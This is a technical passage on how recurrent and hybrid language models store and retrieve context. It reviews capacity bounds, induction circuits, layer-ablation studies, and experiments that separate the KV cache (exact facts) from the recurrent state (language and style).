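Suppose a model has to copy n random tokens from a vocabulary of V. There are Vⁿ possible texts, and the state must be different for each of them, or the model will confuse two texts. A state of B bits has at most 2^B values, so

```
B ≥ n log₂ V
```

The state therefore has to grow in proportion to the text. Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute this limit on copying to Jelassi and colleagues. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, proves a similar bound for recalling pairs. It applies to any model whose state and computation per token stay fixed as the text grows, so a better update rule cannot avoid it. A KV cache is not subject to this bound because it adds an entry for every token.

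With a vocabulary of 131,072, each random token carries 17 bits. One 128-by-128 state at 16 bits per number could hold at most 15,420 tokens, and 24 layers of 32 heads, with one such state per head, could hold nearly 12 million. By bit count alone, a large recurrent model could copy a very long text. Real models do much worse, and in Zhou's experiments all five architectures stayed below the theoretical limit.

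Interference sets a tighter limit. At most 128 keys of width 128 can be mutually perpendicular, so the 129th pair must overlap with some of the others. A model can still answer correctly as long as the right token scores above all the rest. For their simplified Mamba, Koren and colleagues predict a recall probability of about

```
Φ( √(N D / (a F + N)) − √(2 ln V) )
```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, N is the state width, D is the embedding width, F is the number of facts and a is a constant. Accuracies from trained models fell along this curve, although the full Mamba needed an adjusted constant. When F is large, doubling the number of facts requires doubling N × D to keep the same accuracy. For V = 1,024, the second term is about 3.7, the same margin that a softmax lookup needs among 1,024 distractors, since in both cases the right item has to beat the best of about a thousand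 noisy rivals.

A recurrent model can fail to retrieve tokens that its state has room for, because it has not learned to protect them from later input. Boesch and Wee gave two-layer models only four pairs, followed by distractors and then a question. All 45 runs of the recurrent models scored at chance, even with texts of 64 tokens, while attention scored perfectly. Yet their Gated DeltaNet with a convolution had stored 32 pairs almost without error. When they varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, seven of ten runs of this same architecture learned the task, compared with one of ten runs trained with more questions per text but a fixed distance.

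Like a relay of sliding-window heads, a recurrent layer has to decide what to keep before it sees the question.

### The same algorithm or only the same behaviour

Small Mamba models probably do run the algorithm if it is defined as pairing each token with the one before it, finding the pair that matches the current token, and outputting its partner. Koren and colleagues could read the pairs out of the state. Wang, Ge and colleagues used path patching to trace the two halves of a pair, A and B, through one layer of a model trained on ordinary text. Their evidence is weaker because path patching shows which information the prediction depends on, but not that A serves as the key and B as the value.

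If the induction algorithm means the two-layer circuit of a previous-token head and an induction head, Mamba uses a different one. It can do both steps in one layer, and it adds the pairs of adjacent tokens together in its state instead of storing them separately. An induction head can pick out one pair among thousands, while Mamba's state returns a blend that gets noisier as pairs accumulate. Knowing only that a model does induction is therefore not enough to predict how it will fail on a long text.

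For Falcon3-Mamba-7B and RecurrentGemma, the evidence so far shows the same behaviour and roughly where in the model it occurs. The name task in Mamba-370M is in between, because one layer is well studied but the algorithm around it is unknown.

Editing the state directly would be a stronger test. If layer 17 of Mamba-130M stores fox→lamp as v kᵀ, and v′ is the value for "tide", then adding (v′ − v) kᵀ to the state should make "fox" retrieve "tide" and barely change pairs with dissimilar keys. Changing k instead should make some other word retrieve "lamp". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's name swap comes closest to this, but it replaced the input from which the layer computes both the key and the value, so it could not test them separately.

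## What fails when attention is removed from a recurrent hybrid

Recurrent layers can store and look up pairs, but their answers get noisier as the state fills. A recurrent hybrid could do its recall in these layers, in its attention layers, or in both. Several teams have tested this by switching off one kind of layer in a trained hybrid and measuring which abilities it loses. Exact retrieval nearly always fails without attention. The recurrent layers' contribution is harder to determine, because removing a whole class of layers can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to what those layers normally do.

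### Twelve heads in an early Jamba model

*Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first large hybrids of attention and Mamba layers. Each block has one full-attention layer and seven Mamba layers, and the released model has four blocks, so only 4 of its 32 layers have attention. Its KV cache takes 4 GB at 256,000 tokens, compared with 32 GB for Mixtral, a full-attention model of similar total size.

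To test the design, they trained attention-only, Mamba-only and hybrid models with 1.3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens each. The Mamba model predicted web text as well as the attention model did, but it did much worse on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attention | Mamba | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 84.1 | 48.8 | 90.9 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 27.9 | 20.2 | 26.6 |
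| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 45.8 | 27.7 | 43.7 |

In the IMDB test, the prompt contains several reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative" and then a new review to label. Mamba often answered "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10". Some of these answers arguably get the sentiment right, so Mamba failed partly because it didn't copy the answer format from the examples.

Lieber and colleagues suspected that Mamba had trouble learning from examples because it lacked induction heads. They examined the hybrid's attention on a review that it had labelled correctly but Mamba had not. In 12 heads across all three attention layers, the final token attended mainly to the labels in the examples. They call this "anecdotal evidence" of an induction mechanism.

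The pattern fits induction, because the final token is the colon after "Sentiment" and a label follows each earlier "Sentiment:". But a head that matched only the colon would also attend to the first word of each review, since the prompt has a colon after every "Passage". A head that attends mainly to labels must be matching more than one token or doing something else, such as attending to sentiment words. A test on repeated random tokens could help separate these explanations. Lieber and colleagues report no ablation of the 12 heads, so we don't know whether the answer depended on them.

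Their example head is in the first attention layer, which is more informative. If it is an induction head, no earlier attention head could have marked each label with the token before it, so the Mamba layers below must have done this, which their short convolutions could do. Jamba also performed about equally well with and without explicit position encoding, and Lieber and colleagues presume that the Mamba layers supply position implicitly. Both observations are consistent with an induction circuit split between Mamba and attention layers, but neither tests this directly.

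### Removing heads until retrieval collapses

Zani, Michalak and Abreu, in *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, removed attention heads from RecurrentGemma-2B and ran a needle-in-a-haystack test. With every head off, retrieval failed completely, but the general quality of the model's text fell only modestly. Two of the ten heads were enough to restore nearly all of the retrieval performance.

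Michalak and Abreu extended the experiment to two more models in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*. They ranked heads by the entropy of their attention weights:

```
H = −Σ a_t log₂ a_t, over all tokens t
```

A head's entropy is zero when all its attention weight is on one token and 12 bits when the weight is spread evenly over 4,096 tokens. The experiment kept the k heads with the lowest entropy in each attention layer and set the outputs of the rest to zero. It used 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, and the scoring gave partial credit for retrieving pieces of the needle.

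| Model | Attention layers | Heads per layer | Reach of attention | Smallest k before retrieval collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 8 of 26 | 10 | 2,048 tokens | 1 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 12 of 38 | 16 | 2,048 tokens | 2 |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 4 of 32 | 32 | whole text | 4 |

The last column covers runs in which heads were removed only while the model generated its answer. Scores collapsed when about an eighth of the heads were left in the two larger models and a tenth in the smallest. Jamba kept a perfect score down to 27 heads per layer, declined slowly until six, and then dropped steeply. With no heads left, the paper reports a score of zero for all three models, but Michalak's bachelor's thesis on the same experiments, *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*, reports around 3% for Jamba.

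They then tried to recover retrieval from the recurrent layers by giving the model the text and the question twice. On the second pass, the recurrent state can already contain the question, which should help it keep the right facts. The repetition barely changed the scores. With no attention heads, both RecurrentGemma models stayed at zero and Jamba at about 3%.

Michalak and Abreu's results show that these models need attention for retrieval, but they don't support the paper's further conclusion that retrieval depends exclusively on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to it. Even if the recurrent layers prepared the keys or queries that an attention head uses, removing the head would make retrieval fail just as completely.

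The claim that about 15% of the heads are enough also needs care. The method chooses heads while the model is running, so the five it keeps in a Jamba layer can change from one step to the next. It keeps heads with low entropy, but these are not always useful. An idle head that puts all its attention on the start marker has near-zero entropy, so the method would keep it.

To see what else attention does, they tested Jamba on two broader benchmarks, with either five heads per attention layer or none:

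| Benchmark | Five heads per layer | No heads |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE (basic language understanding) | 9.1 points lower | 6.6 points lower |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 6 points lower | about 42 points lower |

On GLUE, keeping a few heads was slightly worse than keeping none, which Michalak and Abreu take as a sign that their rule for selecting heads is not ideal. The paper's abstract says that keeping 15% of the heads preserved near-perfect retrieval and 84% of MMLU performance. But Michalak reports a relative fall of 7.4% on MMLU and 16.4% on the needle test, so the 84% is probably the needle-test result.

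Without attention, Jamba scored close to chance on MMLU. MMLU itself requires a kind of retrieval, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that attention does much more than retrieval.

### Gather heads and aggregate heads

An MMLU question lists four answers labelled A to D and asks for a letter. A model that knows the answer is an access point still has to find out which letter stands before "Access Point". Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced how Llama-3.1-8B does this and found a mechanism with two steps:

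1. A gather head collects the content of a segment at one token. The newline at the end of each answer attends to that answer's letter and words, so its residual stream holds a summary of the whole line.
2. An aggregate head in a later layer attends from the end of the prompt to these newlines, mostly to the one for the right answer, and brings its content forward.

As in induction, the first step covers only a few neighbouring tokens, while the second may have to reach back across the whole prompt.

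Bick and colleagues cut Llama down to its first 18 layers. In the last two, they kept only head 22 of layer 16, which does the gathering, and head 24 of layer 17, which does the aggregation. This model scored 66% on MMLU. Removing either head lowered the MMLU score to about 25%, the level of guessing, but left the score on knowledge benchmarks at 39%.

The collapse from removing one head is specific to this cut-down model, in which no other head could take over. In the complete Llama, removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 76% on a test of recalling a value from a list of 20 key-value pairs, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%.

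They used the same kind of test to rank heads in several complete models, then removed the most important ones in growing numbers. Llamba is a conversion of Llama that replaces attention with Mamba-2 layers, and Zamba2 is a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention. The knowledge column averages six benchmarks that need little retrieval from the prompt:

| Model | Heads removed | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Knowledge |
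|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 68.5 |
| | 20 | 38.1 | 9.4 | 64.8 |
| Llamba-8B | 0 | 60.7 | not tested | 69.1 |
| | 20 | 59.0 | not tested | 68.6 |
| Zamba2-7B | 0 | 65.1 | 60.5 | 70.6 |
| | 20 | 57.3 | 27.6 | 67.5 |
| | 60 | 36.2 | 7.2 | 66.5 |

Removing attention from Llama and Zamba2 hurt tasks that require referring back to the prompt much more than it hurt knowledge. A simpler explanation for Jamba's MMLU collapse is therefore that the model could no longer match an answer to its letter.

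Llamba barely changed when heads were removed. Bick and colleagues argue that its heads attend less sharply, and that many weak heads therefore share the work that a few strong ones do in Llama. This may be right for the 8-billion-parameter version, but the 3-billion one lost 19% of its MMLU score when the first ten heads were removed and little more after that. Llamba also had less retrieval ability to lose on some tasks. On SWDE, which tests extracting facts from web pages, Llamba-8B scored 20 before any removal, compared with 91 for Llama.

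Bick and colleagues think that recurrent models and transformers use the same two-step mechanism. In the last two layers of cut-down models, they kept only the suspected gather and aggregate heads and restricted each head to the tokens its role requires. They report that MMLU accuracy stayed the same in Llamba and Falcon-Mamba as well as in Llama. Arora and colleagues had found a different mechanism, direct retrieval, in small Mamba models. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that study's shallow models, which were trained on synthetic tasks.

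### Shared attention in Zamba2

Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, and only two sets of attention weights, which it reuses at several depths. The heads that mattered most for key-value recall were all in these shared layers. But Bick and colleagues say they removed only attention heads from Zamba2, so their results don't compare the importance of its attention heads and recurrent heads.

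Sharing also makes the heads hard to count. The list of Zamba2-7B's 50 most important heads contains only nine distinct ones, each listed at several depths. Removing head 28 of the second set at any of four depths left recall at the same 13.9%, possibly because zeroing the shared weights at one depth removed the head at every depth. If so, the list shows which weights retrieval needs but not where in the network retrieval happens.

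A more precise experiment disabled nine attention heads, seven in layer 47 and two in layer 59, only at the last token of the prompt. The heads could still move information between earlier tokens, and the Mamba-2 layers were intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge accuracy stayed at about 70%. The recurrent layers evidently could not take over the heads' lookup at the last token, at least without retraining.

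Adding attention gives a useful check on these results. Bick and colleagues built another version of Llamba by training each recurrent layer separately to imitate the corresponding Llama layer. It scored 33% on MMLU. They then put the original layers back one at a time. Most made little difference or lowered the score, but layer 17 raised it to 50%, and head 24 of that layer alone raised it to 44%. (This result points towards conversions that keep only such heads, and Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, report recovering over 95% of the original model's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks with 2% of its heads.)

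### Removing the recurrent layers

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each kind of layer in turn from two small hybrids. Removing the recurrent part did far more damage to perplexity:

| | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Falcon-H1-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Without attention | 625 | 17.7 |
| Without the recurrent part | 268,337 | 295 |

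The Qwen comparison is lopsided because it removes 18 recurrent layers in one case and six attention layers in the other, along with each removed layer's MLP. Falcon-H1 gives a fairer comparison because each of its 36 blocks runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side and adds their outputs. Borobia and colleagues could therefore switch off one path in every block and keep the other path and all the MLPs. Perplexity rose 53-fold without the recurrent path and 3.2-fold without attention.

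Removing Qwen's six attention layers gave a perplexity of 625, while removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154 over five trials. The researchers cautiously interpret this difference as a sign of redundancy in attention. But one of the random trials removed layer 0, the first recurrent layer, and reached 204,370. The other four averaged about 350, so the attention layers seem to matter more than a typical set of six layers that excludes layer 0.

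Benchmark accuracy separated the two layer types less clearly. Falcon's MMLU score fell to 0.22 or 0.23 whichever type was removed, slightly below guessing, so neither score shows what was lost. The score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, fell from 0.51 to 0.37 without attention and to 0.27 without the recurrent path. Removing attention from only the middle third of the blocks reduced the GSM8K score from 0.40 to zero, while removing the recurrent path there left it at 0.28. This fits Bick and colleagues' finding that GSM8K depends on retrieval heads, though Borobia and colleagues used only 50 questions for these partial removals.

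Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, compared retrieval and ordinary prediction in Qwen3.5. The table gives the rise in the model's loss:

| Layers removed | Questions that require retrieval | Text from books |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Recurrent | 1.5 | 3.7 |

This crossed pattern is better evidence for a division of labour than either drop alone, because general damage would not reverse the order of the two. Lee and colleagues interpret it to mean that attention does precise recall and recurrent layers combine information across the context. The claim about attention agrees with the needle tests. The claim about recurrent layers is less certain, because a recurrent layer can help prediction without carrying information over a long distance.

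### Damage unrelated to memory

Zeroing even one attention head can disturb the layers after it, and zeroing all of a hybrid's attention or all of its recurrent layers is a much bigger change.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, measured how misleading this can be. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one value. Then they altered the first three layers, all recurrent, without changing any attention layer:

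| First three layers | Retrieval accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 10.6 |
| Recurrent part replaced by a linear map of each token | 100% | 44.7 |
| Recurrent outputs set to zero, MLPs kept | 0% | 1,059 |
| Removed entirely | 0% | about 60,000 |

The linear map processes each token separately, so it cannot move information between tokens. Yet it restored retrieval completely and prevented most of the rise in perplexity. Later layers evidently depend on these three to put each token into a usable form, and much of the damage from removing them is unrelated to memory. The same may be true of Borobia and colleagues' extreme result for layer 0. A large rise in perplexity after removing a recurrent layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer was storing context.

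The experiment also shows a gap in Michalak and Abreu's argument. The model retrieved nothing once the first recurrent outputs were removed, even with all its attention intact. By the same reasoning, retrieval would have to depend exclusively on the recurrent layers.

Removal can also make an important component look dispensable. Zeng and colleagues found that layer 19, an attention layer, is the first to retrieve the answer. When they removed the recurrent outputs of the three layers before it, layer 19's weight on the right dictionary entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Accuracy stayed at 100%, because later attention layers recovered the answer, much as backup heads in GPT-2 small took over from the name movers.

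They then kept these recurrent layers and replaced their output at the last token with the output from a prompt about another key. The model answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. The recurrent layers normally determine which entry the attention layer looks for, but measuring accuracy after removing them did not reveal this.

### When the unmodified model is a poor baseline

RecurrentGemma's 2,048-token attention window also complicates the results. Michalak and Abreu tested ten needle positions at each of ten prompt lengths, spaced evenly up to 4,096 tokens. In about a fifth of these prompts, the needle was outside the last token's window, so failures on them may reflect the window instead of the missing heads. Michalak adds that these models applied the window only while generating, not while reading the prompt, so some information from beyond it could still reach the answer.

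The unmodified RecurrentGemma-2B also scored only 50.3% on the test. Michalak and Abreu changed its attention separately while it read the prompt and while it generated the answer:

| While reading the prompt | While generating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 50.3% |
| All attention off | Unchanged | 68.8% |
| Unchanged | Attention to the needle only | 85.7% |
| Unchanged | Attention to everything except the needle | 3.7% |
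| Unchanged | Attention to the needle only, with equal weights | 3.7% |

Hiding the needle during generation nearly eliminated retrieval, which is good evidence that the model reads the needle through attention at that stage. But turning attention off while the model read the prompt raised the score. The unmodified model may often attend to the wrong text, so that removing some of its attention also removes distractions. This explanation is likelier than the usual interpretation of such an ablation, which is that attention at that stage harms retrieval. The score also rose as heads were removed during generation, until only one was left in each layer.

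Removing all of the model's attention heads during reading alone helped, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing even a few during both stages brought its score below 20%. The effect of removing a head therefore depends heavily on when it is removed and what else is missing.

Michalak noticed that the largest weight at the start of generation falls on the needle token that the model has to output next. This explains the equal-weights result, because averaging the weights keeps the needle visible but removes the signal for which of its tokens comes next.

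### Blocking access to the past

A gentler test leaves every layer running and only blocks one kind of layer from accessing earlier text. Lee and colleagues divided each prompt into a context and a question. They reset the recurrent state at the boundary to test attention alone, and masked attention across the boundary to test the recurrent layers alone. Both kinds of layer still worked normally within each part.

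Across the question-answering tests, Qwen3.5-4B scored 30.2% with both attention and the recurrent state available, 20.2% with only attention, and 5.1% with only the recurrent state. Attention mattered more, but blocking the recurrent state still reduced accuracy by a third. With attention alone, the model kept 63% of its accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the context and 46% when it did not. The recurrent state therefore contributes something that a needle test, which asks for exact words, would mostly miss.

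*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) separates the two memories by swapping them, and also finds that exact lookup depends on the KV cache. However, *The Key Handoff* (2026) finds that some retrieval in a two-step lookup happens in recurrent memory after the last attention layer. Removing all attention could easily hide this, because the lookup might fail before reaching that point.

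## Separating the KV cache from the recurrent state

As a recurrent hybrid processes a text, it stores information about it in both the KV cache of its attention layers and the state of its recurrent layers. Both are arrays of numbers, so researchers can save them, empty one, or combine the cache from one text with the state from another, all without disabling any layers. In most of the models tested this way, the cache supplies the exact facts needed to answer a question, and the state largely determines the language and style of the answer.

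### Emptying one memory or mixing two

Kirill Afendulev and three colleagues introduced two such experiments in September 2026, in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. Both start by running the model over a context, such as a dictionary or an instruction. The researchers then set up its memory in one of these ways and give it a question:

```
normal:        cache of A   +  state of A
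cache only:    cache of A   +  empty state
state only:    empty cache  +  state of A
state-swap:    cache of A   +  state of B
```

The "state" here includes the last few inputs held by the short convolutions. Both kinds of layer process the question normally, so only the information carried over from the context changes.

A software problem can easily invalidate the state-only test. Most public implementations use a restored state only if the next input is a single token. If the question arrives as one block, the recurrent layers start from zero without raising an error, and the test measures a model with no context. A state-only score of zero therefore means very little without a check that the model uses the restored state. Afendulev and colleagues checked this by replacing the restored state with zeros and seeing whether the logits changed. In one model, the largest change was exactly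 0 when they fed in the question as one block and 12.1 when they fed it in token by token.

### Facts from the cache, language from the state

The experiments used four small tasks. The model had to look up a word in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, name the item at a given position in a list, answer an English question in the language the context asked for, or answer in the style of a persona such as a pirate. Another language model judged the persona answers.

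| Model | Task | Both | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Dictionary | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| | List position | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| | Language | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| | Persona | 69% | 14% | 49% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Dictionary | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| | List position | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| | Language | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| | Persona | 71% | 6% | 28% |

With only the recurrent state, neither Qwen3.5 nor Falcon-H1 got any of 600 dictionary questions right. Both also failed on very short lists, so limited capacity in the state is an unlikely cause. The two models show the same pattern even though Qwen3.5 alternates attention and recurrent layers and Falcon-H1 runs them side by side.

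The lookup result held in all nine models tested. With only the state, none scored above 2% on either lookup task. The language and persona results varied more. Kimi Linear and OLMo-Hybrid-7B resembled Qwen3.5-4B, but the largest Falcon-H1, with 34 billion parameters, followed the language instruction 41% of the time with only the state and 25% with only the cache. On persona, it scored 18% with only the state and 33% with only the cache.

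The cache contains the language instruction, and the model can report it. When asked which language it should use, Qwen3.5-9B with only the cache gave the right name in English ("French") 90% of the time and in the language itself ("Français") 5% of the time. With only the state, it gave the English name 10% of the time and the native name 95% of the time. A model already set to write French might say "Français" without retrieving the instruction, so the second result doesn't show that the state stores the instruction as a fact. Falcon-H1-3B did not show this reversal.

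### One mixed context

Suppose context A pairs "fox" with "lamp" and asks for answers in French, while context B pairs "fox" with "tide" and asks for answers in German. The state-swap results imply these answers to a question about "fox":

| Cache | State | Word in the answer | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | lamp | French |
| A | B | lamp | German |
| B | A | tide | French |
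| B | B | tide | German |

In the second row, the cache still contains the request for French, and the state comes from a text that paired "fox" with "tide". Each memory could supply both a word and a language, but the model takes the word from one and the language from the other.

Qwen3.5-4B combined the word from the cache with the language from the state on all 600 mixed prompts, and Falcon-H1-3B did so on about 99% of them. Falcon-H1-34B did so on about 72%, because it always gave the word from the cache but often failed to use the language from the state.

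### Words that never appeared

If the state doesn't let a model look up a word, it may still hold something less exact. Afendulev and colleagues tested this with a task from psychology, which *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) also gave to language models. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" tend to remember "sleep" too, although it was never there. Larger language models did not make this mistake in that earlier test, and neither did the hybrids with both memories intact. With only the state, they made it often. The table shows how often each model said that a word had been in the list:

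| Model | Memory | Related word, absent | Unrelated word, absent | Word present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Both | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| | Cache only | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| | State only | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Both | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| | Cache only | 5% | 1% | 71% |
| | State only | 45% | 0% | 72% |

With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted "sleep", which was not in the list, almost as often as words that were, but rejected most unrelated words. The model apparently retained the list's topic but not exactly which words it contained. Overlapping keys could produce this effect. If the keys for "bed" and "dream" are similar to the key for "sleep", a lookup for "sleep" returns a mixture of what the layer stored for them. The state could also just hold a summary of the topic, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

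In another test, the list contained "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the question was whether it contained "sunlight". Qwen3.5-4B with only the recurrent state answered yes 32% of the time. It answered yes 18% of the time when the list contained only the first part of the compound, 5% when it contained only the second, and 10% when it contained neither. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts of words but not the information about which parts belong together.

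This evidence is weaker. Two parts could also have more effect than one because each adds a little to a general familiarity signal and the model answers yes above some threshold. The model recognised only 53% of the compounds that were in the list. In Qwen3.5-27B, the second part alone produced as many false answers as both parts together.

### Natural questions and longer texts

The contexts in these tests are short and artificial. In an October 2026 study, Lee and colleagues blocked one path to earlier tokens at a time, using six question-answering datasets with contexts averaging 84,000 tokens.

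Both studies found that attention matters more than the recurrent state for finding facts. Their results seem to conflict on whether the state alone can supply any facts, since Qwen3.5-4B with only the state scored 0% on the dictionary but 5.1% on Lee and colleagues' questions. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. A model can't guess which arbitrary word a dictionary pairs with "fox", but guessing can earn points on Lee and colleagues' questions because one of their datasets lists the possible answers and two others give partial credit for overlapping words. Lee and colleagues don't report a score for answering without context, so some of the 5.1% may come from guessing.

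Their results with attention alone are better evidence that the state contributes to content as well as style. Losing the state hurt accuracy more when the answer was not in the text word for word. It also hurt more when a question needed several pieces of evidence. The model kept 50% of its accuracy on those questions, compared with 60% on questions that needed only one. The idea that the cache supplies facts and the state supplies style therefore works for a dictionary but is too simple for a long document, where the state seems to help with conclusions that no single passage contains.

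### Training changes the division

Lee and colleagues then asked whether training could make the model use its recurrent layers more. Ordinary fine-tuning on question answering did not. They added a second loss, computed on a pass in which attention could not reach the context:

```
L = L_normal + 0.25 × L_blocked
```

To lower the second term, the model has to answer from what its recurrent layers carry forward. For comparison, they also tried the opposite loss, which resets the recurrent state and leaves attention free. The results for Qwen3.5-4B were:

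| Training | Both routes | Attention only | Recurrence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 20.2% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| With attention-blocked loss | 38.5% | 23.7% | 22.8% |
| With state-reset loss | 35.6% | 28.0% | 11.3% |

The attention-blocked loss more than quadrupled the recurrence-only score without any change to the architecture, so the size of the state was not what limited the original score to 5%. How recall is divided between attention and the state seems to be partly learned. In ordinary training, attention can nearly always retrieve a fact when it is needed, so there is little training pressure to store the fact in the state as well.

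The overall gain came mainly from three datasets with long contexts. On NarrativeQA, for example, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 33.7%. Accuracy fell slightly on two other datasets. In Nemotron-H-4B, which has 24 Mamba-2 layers and four attention layers, the same loss raised accuracy with both routes from 31.0% to 36.2%. The paper breaks accuracy down by route only for Qwen3.5-4B.

*Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) also supports this explanation. Hybrids of linear attention and sliding-window attention recalled facts from long texts much better when trained with a 128-token window than with a 2,048-token window. Randomly varying the window size during training worked at least as well as keeping it short. The recurrent layers apparently learn to retain more information when attention covers less of the text.

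However, in the last row of Lee and colleagues' results, the recurrence-only score more than doubled even though the state-reset loss doesn't reward the model for storing more in its state. Some of the improvement could come from better guesses, or from the model adapting to a missing memory. Giving the trained model the state from an unrelated document would help to settle this, because any remaining accuracy could not come from memory of the right text. Lee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a full-attention model with two added memories, but they don't report one for the recurrent state.

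### Whether mismatched memories could cause the effect

Normal use of the model does not produce a full cache alongside an empty state, so the model might fail because the combination is unfamiliar rather than because information has been lost. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three popular kinds of intervention push a model's activations outside their natural range, even when the model still behaves as expected. *The Key Handoff* raises the same objection to dropping one of a hybrid's two memories. Afendulev and colleagues accept that this may explain part of their result.

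Work on reusing caches gives some idea of how large the problem is. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Replay*, kept Qwen3.5-4B's cache and set its state to zero. They then rebuilt the state by running the recurrent layers over only the last 5% of the text. The first three rows below are for texts of about 16,000 tokens:

| Test | Normal | State set to zero | State rebuilt from last 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
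| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Following a chain of variables | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Finding the most common words | 99% | 22% | 99% |
| Average of all eight tests | 96.0% | 41.5% | 95.9% |

Zeroing the recurrent state cut the model's average score by more than half, and replacing it with a state built from only the last 5% of the text restored nearly all of the loss. Most of the drop therefore did not come from losing information the state had stored directly from the first 95%. The rebuilt state could still have held some of that information indirectly, because it was computed from layer inputs recorded during a run over the whole text, and attention may already have added earlier facts to those inputs.

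In a follow-up by the same group, *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the recurrent state from the recorded inputs of only 16 tokens near the end of the text. Qwen3.5-4B kept 94% of its normal score on the RULER long-text tests and OLMo-Hybrid-7B kept 84%, so models differ in how much of the state's history they need.

The 1% score for language with only the cache does not prove that the state held the language instruction, because emptying the state may have removed something more general that the model needs to act on any instruction. Emptying the cache also removes the start marker that idle heads attend to, which could disturb the attention layers and contribute to the state-only failures.

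The swap experiment answers much of this objection. Both memories come from normal runs, and the model produces fluent answers with the predicted word in the predicted language. General confusion would lower accuracy, but it would not make the model pick B's language and A's word nearly every time.

Other work suggests that hybrids still work fairly well with a recurrent state computed from only part of the input. *LinearKV* (Liu, Qi et al., 2026) started the recurrent layers from the state of a single 512-token block and recomputed about 20% of the tokens. Two Gated DeltaNet hybrids recovered up to 92% of their normal quality this way, and a Mamba-2 hybrid recovered 87% in one setting. Mathematically combining the states of all the blocks recovered only 47% in the Mamba-2 hybrid, so an artificial state can do more harm than an incomplete one.

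A recurrent state can even be useful to a different model. *LatentPort* (Villani, 2026) had Qwen3.5-4B read 4,096 tokens of a book, then passed its KV cache and recurrent state to Qwen3.5-9B, which predicted the next 64 tokens. The translated cache alone gave the larger model 12% of the benefit of reading the text itself. Adding the smaller model's state, copied unchanged, raised this to 88%. The 12% figure includes the effects of cache translation errors and an empty state, so it does not measure how useful a cache is.

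The swap doesn't rule out a contribution from B's state. Both contexts had the same format, so B's state was already suited to a dictionary question and might have helped the lookup in the same ways A's state would have. The experiment also shows only which memory prevails when the two conflict, not everything each one contains. For instance, *The Key Handoff* found that late recurrent layers can look up some facts. The swap covered only dictionary words and languages, so the persona and false-memory results depend on emptying one memory.

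Researchers could also pair A's cache, which comes from a context with an instruction to answer in French, with the state from a similar context that has a dictionary but no language instruction. An answer in French would mean that the cache can set the language as long as the state doesn't hold a conflicting instruction. An answer in English would be stronger evidence that the instruction has to be in the state.

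### What a study of heads can miss

Suppose a researcher tries to explain the answer with "lamp" in German using only attention heads. Retrieval scores might identify the heads that copy "lamp", and ablating those heads might remove the word from the answer. But the cache these heads read contains a request for French, so nothing in it explains why the answer is in German. If the model were asked about the instruction, the same heads might attend to the word "French" and copy it. So in a hybrid, a head that attends to an instruction isn't necessarily the reason the model follows it.

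Attention heads may still be involved in the choice of language. Attention layers ran while the model read context B, and their outputs fed the recurrent layers that built B's state. Recurrent layers also affect what later heads attend to, as Zeng and colleagues showed when they changed which dictionary entry the attention layers retrieved. The swap shows that information about language reaches the answer through the state, but it doesn't identify which layers put it there or which ones act on it.

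To remove an instruction's influence from a hybrid model, a researcher has to change the recurrent state as well as the KV cache. Deleting only the instruction's KV cache entries may stop the model from quoting it but leave the model's behaviour much the same.

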